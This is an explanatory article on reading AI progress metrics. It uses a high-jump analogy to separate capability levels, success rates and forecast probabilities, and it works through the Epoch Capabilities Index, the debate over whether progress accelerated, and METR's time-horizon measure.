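# Interpreting AI progress metrics: capability level versus the probability of reaching a threshold

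## Four questions that one progress figure can be taken to answer

Progress metrics for artificial intelligence (AI) describe what AI systems can do, how fast their abilities grow, or when people expect them to reach some further point. These numbers often appear without their units. A reader who sees "60" or "60%" in a headline may take it for a system's position on a scale of ability, the share of some set of tasks that the system completes today, the probability that AI has already passed some important point, or the probability that it will pass that point by a given year. One of these quantities can be 60 while the others are close to 0 or 100, and evidence about one may be of little use in estimating another.

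### Benchmark, index, threshold and forecast

A benchmark is a standardised test. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include sets of hard multiple-choice questions, software engineering problems, and work-related tasks in simulated offices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and divided each into a task, a metric that scores the task, and the phenomenon that the two together stand for. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school maths word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A benchmark score measures performance on the task and is only a proxy for the phenomenon.

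An evening of high jumps at set heights works as a benchmark for the jumper. The bars are the task, clearing them is the metric, and jumping ability is the phenomenon being measured. If the stands go no higher than 1.50 m and she clears every bar, the results show only that she can jump at least that high. AI researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and they then write a harder one. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the old one.

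An index is one number built from several measurements. The club could make one by combining her high jump, long jump and sprint results, with a weight for each. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes economic and social statistics, says such composite indexes are much easier to interpret than trying to find a common trend across many separate indicators. But it warns that users often misread them because they cannot see how the indexes were made. Among AI measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a single scale of ability. The "AGI score" is a composite index named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no single agreed definition but loosely means AI that can do most human work.

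A threshold is a point whose crossing matters for a decision or a forecast. For the jumper it might be 1.85 m, if that height qualifies her for the national championships. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several from AI governance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can count operations from its own records, but evaluators have to infer from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of ability.

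A forecast is a statement about an outcome the forecaster does not yet know. A careful forecast includes a probability and a date, such as a 60% chance that she clears 1.85 m by the end of next season.

### Four readings of "60"

Suppose the club gives its high jumpers one point for each centimetre above 1.20 m, so 60 points correspond to 1.80 m, and a clubhouse notebook has "60" beside her name. All figures for the jumper, here and below, are invented.

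| Reading | For the jumper | What would make it true | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | She stands at 60 points: 1.80 m is the height she clears half the time | Half her attempts at 1.80 m succeed in the long run | A fact about her, on the club's scale |
| Success rate | She clears a bar at 1.79 m in 60% of attempts | About 60 in 100 attempts at that height succeed under the same conditions | A fact about her, at one height and in stated conditions |
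| Probability that a threshold is already behind her | Her coach is 60% sure that she can already clear 1.85 m, which she has never tried | She can or she cannot; the 60% is sound if it fits what the coach knows | A forecaster's knowledge of the present |
| Arrival probability | Her coach gives a 60% chance that she clears 1.85 m by the end of next season | She does or does not by that day; only a run of such forecasts tests the 60% | A forecaster's knowledge of the future |

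When a number is given without its unit, readers supply their own, and not always the same one. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain falls after 3 out of 10 days like today. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, compared with a fifth to a third of respondents in the European cities, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The difference matters because a person who expects rain for 30% of the day takes for granted that it will rain.

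The same paper describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that experts always name the reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. A benchmark score of 60% also needs a reference class, because it could come either from a system that always solves the same 60 questions out of 100 and never the other 40, or from one that solves each question in 60 of every 100 attempts.

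### From a level to a success rate: log-odds and the logistic function

A level and a success rate are both facts about the jumper, and a formula connects them. Teachers of test theory often introduce it with the high jump. Bond, Yan and Heene use a high-jump competition in *Important Principles of Measurement Made Explicit*, and Holster and Lake (2014), in *How High Can They Jump*, work through made-up results for several jumpers with 15 attempts at each height. Their first jumper always clears 1.0 m and never clears 1.8 m. Her success rate falls gradually between those heights, and she succeeds more often than not up to 1.5 m, so Holster and Lake put her ability at about 1.5 m. A jumper who clears every bar, or none, can only be placed above the highest bar or below the lowest.

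The formula works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, here 1.39. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity with zero at an even chance, which makes them convenient for a scale of ability, where no natural floor or ceiling exists. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the statistical models that place test-takers and questions on one scale, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. The logistic function turns log-odds *x* back into a probability *P*:

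*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Its graph is an S-shaped curve that starts near 0%, passes through 50% at *x* = 0 and levels off towards 100%. To use it for the jumper, we also need the distance that corresponds to one unit of log-odds, which we assume is 2.5 cm.

| Log-odds | Odds | Success rate | Height of the bar, for a jumper at 1.80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.800 m |
| 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.765 m |
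| 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 1.726 m |
| 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 1.685 m |

Lowering the bar by 3.5 cm raises her success rate from 50% to 80%. Raising it from 95% to 99% requires lowering the bar by 4.1 cm. The same step in ability therefore changes the success rate a lot in the middle of the curve and only a little at its ends. Her success rate falls in the same way when the bar is above her level. It is 12% at 1.85 m, where her log-odds are −2, and under 2% at 1.90 m.

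The 2.5 cm scale matters as much as the level. If one unit of log-odds corresponded to 5 cm, the same jumper at the same level of 1.80 m would clear 1.765 m in 67% of attempts instead of 80%. In *How much can a human being lift?*, Leonelli (2026) fitted a model of the same logistic form to 117,892 attempts in Olympic weightlifting. In this model, a lifter succeeds half the time at a weight equal to their capability, 73% of the time one unit of scale below it, and 88% of the time two units below. Leonelli could not estimate the size of the unit from the competition results, because athletes choose their own weights and the data show little about how far below their limit they choose. He had to set it using separate evidence on how much maximal strength varies between attempts.

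His study also bears on the personal best, the most common stand-in for a level. A lifter who makes 180 kg and 185 kg and then misses 190 kg has a recorded best of 185 kg. The record can understate ability, since the lifter might have managed 188 kg. It can also overstate ability, since a success may be partly due to luck. When Leonelli fitted the distribution of ability to best lifts alone, the estimated ceiling for men was 6 kg higher in one of the sport's two lifts and 12 kg higher in the other. Similarly, if the high jumper's best is 1.83 m, that is a single event. It is unremarkable given her level of 1.80 m, because she clears 1.83 m about once in four attempts.

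### Facts about a system and states of knowledge

Nobody can observe a capability level directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an AI capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure the way they would a person's height. Assigning a level to a system still makes a claim about that system, and test results can contradict it. For example, a high jumper who fails at low bars but clears high ones does not fit any single position on the scale. Holster and Lake would have the examiner check for a recording error, a late start or cheating before assigning her one.

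A success rate is easier to check because it takes only counting, but the observed rate can differ from the underlying one. If she clears 1.79 m in 15 of 25 attempts, her success rate that afternoon is exactly 60%, but an underlying rate anywhere between roughly 40% and 77% would fit the result. Few AI benchmarks address this uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

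Assigning a probability to "she can already clear 1.85 m", a height she has not tried, requires a definition of "can". If her level is 1.80 m, she clears 1.85 m in 12% of attempts, and her chance of clearing it at least once in the three tries a competition allows is about 32% if the tries are independent. She can therefore clear it occasionally, but not at least half the time. Suppose "can" has the stricter meaning, and she has trained all winter without jumping. Her coach thinks it 60% likely that her level has risen to 1.85 m and 40% likely that it is still 1.80 m. The chance that her next attempt at 1.85 m succeeds is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 35%. The 60% is the coach's confidence that she has reached the 1.85 m level, which is different from both the level itself and her success rate.

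She jumps and clears the bar. By Bayes' rule, the coach should now be 86% sure that she has reached the higher level (0.30 divided by 0.35). If she had failed, the probability would have dropped to 46%. The probability changed because the coach learned more about her ability, which was the same before and after the jump. Another coach who had watched her train could reasonably have started from a different probability.

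The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, shows the same shift with a coin. He asks for the probability of heads before a flip, then flips, peeks, covers the coin and asks again. Most people hesitate and repeat "50–50", although the outcome is now settled and they just don't know it. The covered coin corresponds to the untried bar, and the coin still to be flipped corresponds to next season. An arrival probability also depends on factors other than how high she jumps today, such as injuries, a change of coach, or how many competitions she enters. It must be at least as high as the probability that she has already passed the threshold, provided both refer to the same threshold and passing it once is enough.

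No single outcome can prove a probability of 60% right or wrong. Spiegelhalter points out that we can measure the temperature, but there is no "probability-ometer" for the chance of rain. He prefers to take all the occasions when a forecaster gives a 70% chance and check whether the event happens about 70% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) similarly separates the support that evidence lends to a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The coach's 60% is a degree of confidence, which ought to follow the evidence. A success rate looks like a physical feature, but Spiegelhalter would resist even that in most cases, because it presupposes endless repetitions of essentially the same situation. He makes exceptions for a few well-controlled processes, such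 as dice, roulette wheels and computers' pseudorandom number generators. An athlete fits poorly with these because they tire between attempts. A language model with fixed settings fits better, since software picks its words with pseudorandom numbers and a tester can start every run from the same state. This reasoning applies to success rates on a fixed set of tasks, but not to the probability that AI will reach some threshold by 2030, because that event happens once or not at all.

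People easily confuse these readings in public discussion. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of time horizons, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. It projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results carry over to real software work. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many people took the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within those five years. The essay objects to this inference because the tasks came mostly from software engineering and related fields, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Estimating the probability of AGI by a given date from success rates on such tasks requires further assumptions about whether the trend lasts, whether other kinds of work follow it, and what counts as AGI. The objection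 would therefore hold even if AGI did arrive on that schedule.

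## Capability level: what a position on a scale means

Language model capability has no natural unit, like metres for a high jump, so researchers rely on benchmark scores. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, saturate within a few years and seldom cover every model that someone wants to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine those scores into a single scale. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

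### How the index places a model

The method is item response theory (IRT). It comes from educational testing, where pupils often sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of results. The Rasch model is its simplest form. For the ECI, the test-takers are AI models, and each benchmark counts as one long question that a model can get partly right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps it:

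expected score = σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>)

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m* (its ECI), *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope, *α<sub>b</sub>*, sets how fast the score rises as capability passes the difficulty. The Rasch model has no equivalent parameter. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

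Equal steps in capability give unequal steps in score, as the formula shows for these two benchmarks:

| Log-odds | Expected score | Gain in score | ECI needed on ARC-AGI | ECI needed on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 150.2 | 157.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 154.9 | 170.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 159.7 | 182.9 |

On ARC-AGI, each row is about 4.8 ECI points above the last, but above 50% the gain in score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. A plot of the scores alone would make progress seem to slow down even though capability rose steadily. Below 50%, progress would seem to speed up, because the same steps take the score from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%.

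Overlapping results let us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle one scored 88%. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scored 27% and a new one scored 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, ten ECI points correspond to one unit of log-odds. The middle model is then 20 points above the old one and 20 points below the new one, so the new model is 40 points above the old one. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard benchmark and the new model about 98% on the easy one.

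Nobody knows the slopes in advance, but overlap helps to estimate them too. If two models are one unit of log-odds apart on one benchmark and two units apart on another, the second benchmark is twice as steep. Epoch's software therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible pairs. They looked for the values with the smallest squared errors. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the mean with a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any rising trend over time has to come from the scores.

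Scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of a model's position on the scale. Epoch allows for random error in each score, and the allowance shrinks towards the ends. On a benchmark where the error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the middle, it is 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. But the curve relating capability to expected score is much flatter there, so with a slope of 0.1 the smaller error corresponds to about 9 ECI points, compared with 4 in the middle. For this reason Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Estimates of a benchmark's difficulty have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think theirs are probably too high for the hardest new benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

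Someone has to choose the scale's origin and unit, because the scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4 at 1.60. Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at its "medium" setting, one of several that control how long the model reasons.

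These values come from the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
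| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The two anchor models have no uncertainty interval because Epoch uses them to define the scale. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors, and it tends to widen with distance from them. Scores also change when Epoch refits the whole table with new data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data, so a one-point difference between editions doesn't indicate that a model has changed.

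### Equal scores, different levels

Turning an accuracy into a level requires a theory of how ability produces right answers, and the same accuracy can correspond to different levels under two reasonable theories. Suppose two systems both attempt the same two equally difficult questions, which have slopes of 1 and 3. System A gets only the first right and system B gets only the second right, so each has an accuracy of 50%.

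The Rasch model gives every question the same slope, so it assigns the two systems the same ability. If the second question's slope is three times the first's, a right answer to it counts three times as much. The best-fitting ability *θ*, measured from the questions' difficulty, is then the solution of σ(*θ*) + 3σ(3*θ*) = 1 for system A and σ(*θ*) + 3σ(3*θ*) = 3 for system B. This gives about −0.45 for A and +0.45 for B, a difference of nearly one unit. The accuracies alone give no reason to prefer either model's estimates. The choice depends on whether the second question separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply, which only results from other systems can show.

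Guessing has a similar effect. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate and divides by the remaining range, so a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / 75, or 47%. The log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.13, which lowers the estimated level by about 5 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects WeirdML results in this way and also allows for questions on which even the best possible answer scores below 100%.

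A model with a single capability level can score very differently on different benchmarks. In a data set that Epoch AI published for interpreting the index, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers for an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Most of that gap comes from the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks, which the formula takes into account.

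The method gives each model a single number for everything, which makes any gap the formula misses more of a problem. Ho and colleagues write that capability "of course" involves more than one number, and that they chose one for simplicity. The fit is still fairly good, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field, so Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well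 on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but zero is a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, where none of the quantity is left, and "twice as much" makes sense only on this kind of scale. Height is on a ratio scale. The athletics club's points, one for each centimetre above 1.20 m, form an interval scale. A jumper with 60 points clears 30 cm more than one with 30 points, but not twice the height, because 1.80 m is only 20% more than 1.50 m.

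The ECI is an interval scale at best, so ratios between its values are not meaningful. Epoch's trend line for the best models reaches 167 in mid-October 2026, and a model there would look 11% more capable than GPT-5, which is at 150. If Epoch had put its anchors at 30 and 50, every value would be 100 lower and the same model would look 34% more capable (67 compared with 50), although every predicted score would be the same. The change of scale since the original paper has had this effect on real models. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues but 19% above it on Epoch's. The club's points can be converted back to metres to compute a proper ratio, but the ECI has no equivalent conversion because nobody knows what zero capability would be.

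Differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 20% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the ECI it is 16%, and newer data and a different fitting method can explain the change. Epoch AI says a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point jump adds 2.1 to a model's log-odds on ARC-AGI and 0.8 on WeirdML, whatever level it starts from.

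Ranking models requires the fewest assumptions, but it still requires enough data. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159.0 to 164.9, well above GPT-5's score of 150. Claude Fable 5 scores 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals overlap almost entirely, so the index gives hardly any reason to rank one above the other.

### "Percent of the way"

Unlike a ratio, a share of the distance covered uses only differences, so it stays the same if the scale's zero point or unit changes. It still depends on the chosen starting point and on which quantity one cares about.

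A hypothetical threshold at an ECI of 200 is 73.8 points above GPT-4, which scores 126.2. A model at 167 has covered 40.8 of those points, or 55%. But if the quantity of interest doubles every 5 points, as METR's time horizon roughly did when Epoch launched the index, the remaining 33 points are 6.6 doublings. The quantity still has to grow about 97-fold, so the model is only about 1% of the way to the threshold when measured by that quantity.

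| Starting point | What counts as distance | Share covered at 167 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (96.0) | ECI points | 68% |
| GPT-4 (126.2) | ECI points | 55% |
| GPT-5 (150) | ECI points | 34% |
| GPT-4 (126.2) | A quantity that doubles every 10 points | 10% |
| GPT-4 (126.2) | A quantity that doubles every 5 points | 1% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-4 came out within three weeks of each other, so even the choice between two starting points from early 2023 changes the answer by 13 percentage points. None of these shares indicates how likely AI is to reach 200 or how soon it might. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year, the last 33 points would take about 2.4 years, whether the reader has "55%" or "1%" in mind.

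### Whether capability has a natural scale

Claims that progress is speeding up, or that one new model was a bigger improvement than another, require a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in capability. Probably no measure of AI provides such a scale.

The ECI's equal steps come from the choice of the logistic function. Define a new quantity *K* = 2<sup>*C*/5</sup>, which doubles whenever the ECI rises by 5 points, and convert the benchmark difficulties in the same way. The formula for the expected score becomes

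expected score = 1 / (1 + (*K<sub>b</sub>* / *K<sub>m</sub>*)<sup>*p*</sup>), where *p* = 5*α<sub>b</sub>* / ln 2

This is the same formula in other symbols, so a model 5 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty has an expected score of 74% in both versions. Benchmark results fit the ECI and *K* equally well, but linear growth on one scale is exponential growth on the other. If the rising curve that relates capability to score could also have a different shape for each benchmark, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

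Neither axis matches intuition everywhere. On the *K* axis, models gained 5 points in the four months of 2025 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, as much as in all the progress from zero to GPT-5. Hardly anyone who used both models would say they differ that much. On the ECI, the same step is a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. That seems more sensible, but the benchmark scores don't support it over the *K* axis.

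Even a perfect scale of test performance would not measure how useful a system is for a particular purpose. Suppose a hospital uses AI to transcribe doctors' notes. A fall in the error rate from 42% to 41% makes no practical difference, while a fall from 2% to 1% might let the hospital stop checking every page. If the AI is instead suggesting ideas for new drugs, the first occasional success might matter most. A scale on which equal steps meant equal gains in usefulness would therefore have to be different for these two uses. Capability is a construct, and it may have no natural unit.

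Ho and colleagues defend their choice of formula on practical grounds. They wanted to see whether the simplest one would give informative results, and they found that its ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. This match supports the order of the models well but the size of the steps between them only loosely, because users can rarely tell whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Claims about the speed of progress depend on the size of those steps.

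### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch's April 2026 report makes the fullest case for an acceleration. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly from the following six months, and repeated this as they added data.

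Progress since 2023 accelerated on three of the four measures, with WeirdML the exception. Two separate straight lines gave better predictions than one. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the other was for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the September 2026 update, the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

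The researchers reached the same conclusion using record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, and two kinds of daily series. One of the daily series is designed so that more frequent releases alone don't make progress look faster.

The choice of axis could explain a gradual acceleration, but not a sudden break. Replacing the ECI with a smooth rising function of it, such as *K*, stretches some regions of the scale and squeezes others, but it changes all rates of improvement at a given level by the same factor. Epoch's two trend lines pass through similar levels, around 136 or 137, at 14 and 6 points a year. Both rates would therefore change by nearly the same factor, and reasoning models would still improve more than twice as fast. A gradual acceleration could disappear on a different axis, since a suitable one can straighten a smooth curve. Epoch reports that several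 smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well when each measure was taken singly.

A change in the mix of benchmarks is a more plausible explanation for the apparent acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the fields in which developers trained those models hardest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models had been steadily gaining 6 points a year in general knowledge and 14 in mathematics and coding. An index with 90% of its weight on knowledge would rise by 6.8 points a year. If the weights then swapped, it would rise by 13.2, although progress in neither skill had sped up. The ECI is more complicated than a weighted average, but it also summarises many skills in one number, so a change in the mix of tests can change what that number measures.

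METR's time horizon might share this fault. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work, and its longer ones are whole programming and research problems from a different collection. If scores on the longer tasks rise more steeply with ability, the trend will bend upwards where models move from one collection to the other. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, and presented METR's 40% acceleration in October 2024 as consistent with it. But two measures with a similar join in a similar place would agree even if the models' progress had not sped up, so the agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

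Epoch's mathematics index addresses part of this, because it covers only one subject and still accelerates. But it also combines different sets of problems, older ones from school competitions and the newer, much harder FrontierMath. Progress on WeirdML, which uses one collection throughout, stayed linear, as the measurement explanation would predict. Epoch offers another explanation that also fits, which is that developers have not specially trained their models for WeirdML's conditions of five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

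There is good evidence that models have improved faster since 2024 on mathematics and programming tests, where software can check the answers. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. We don't yet know whether capability in general accelerated. Finding out would take broad tests outside these fields, with the same questions for models from 2023 onwards and enough range to avoid saturation, rather than more points on the same charts. Epoch says the shortage of such wide-ranging benchmarks is the main limit on its analysis.

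### Uses that ask less of the scale

Many practical questions can be answered using only the order of models on the scale and the dates they reached each level. Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that level, in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change those dates, but gaming the benchmarks could, because a developer that tunes a model to the tests raises its ECI without making it more capable elsewhere. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. If so, the true lag is longer.

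A company can also apply the method to models that outsiders have never seen. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic runs its own version, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. The website Globaia reports that METR used that version to assess whether AI research at Anthropic is accelerating.

The most useful way to interpret an ECI value on its own is to convert it back into expected benchmark scores. At Claude Fable 5's level of 162.5, the formula gives 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML. These scores are more informative than the ECI value alone, and anyone can check them against actual results.

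## Success rate: the probability of completing a task now

A system's success rate depends on the tasks it is given. A system that completes 90% of ten-minute programming jobs may complete only 30% of those that take a day. METR uses this decline to express ability as a length of time. It estimates the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a system's success rate drops to 50% or 80%. Hours are easier to picture than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they are also easier to misinterpret.

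### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The method needs results from people and AI models on the same tasks, which are mostly software jobs that a program can score, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the current one, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228.

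METR first measures how long each task takes people. About four software engineers attempt each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value set by an expert. Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and each attempt either passes or fails.

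METR fits a logistic curve to these results, separately for each model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log<sub>2</sub>(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *s* is the increase in the log-odds of success each time the task length halves. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 1.39.

A time horizon is therefore a capability level expressed through a success rate. It is like the high jumper's 1.80 m, the height she clears half the time, but with task length in place of bar height. The time the AI itself takes isn't part of the calculation. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or work all night on a one-hour task and fail. *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, wrongly says that METR's chart shows "how long you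 can reasonably expect an AI system to keep working" before it gets stuck or needs help.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80%

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings of task length and raises the log-odds of success from 0 to 1.39, so each halving adds 0.405, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds are even at 4 hours 49 minutes, 3 to 2 (60%) at about 2 hours 25 minutes, and 9 to 4 (69%) at 1 hour 12 minutes. On one-hour tasks the curve gives about 71%.

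The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of about an eighth of a second. Neither number is reliable. Even the 99% figure requires extending the curve almost eight halvings below the 80% horizon, where a few faulty tasks or scoring errors would decide the result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of the time already succeeded almost always on the shortest tasks, and Opus 4.5 is stronger than those models.

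The model's improvement over earlier ones also looks different at the two horizons. According to The Decoder, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest yet recorded, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. A reader who needs dependable work would therefore see little improvement.

Part of that contrast may come from fitting a separate slope for each model. Alexander Barry of METR tried giving all models the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this predicts results on unseen tasks better. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so a model that sets a record at one level also sets a record at the other.

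### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose that every minute of a task, again in human time, carries the same chance of a mistake from which the system doesn't recover. Its success rate then decays like the activity of a radioactive substance:

*p* = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

The 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a system that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the half-life. The table compares the two curves for Claude Opus 4.5, using the same 50% horizon for both.

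| Length of task in human time | Success rate on METR's logistic curve | Success rate with a constant rate of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 93 minutes instead of 27, and the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes instead of 7 seconds. This difference matters a lot for one-hour jobs, but a reader who knows only that the model's horizon is "4 hours 49 minutes" can't tell which column applies.

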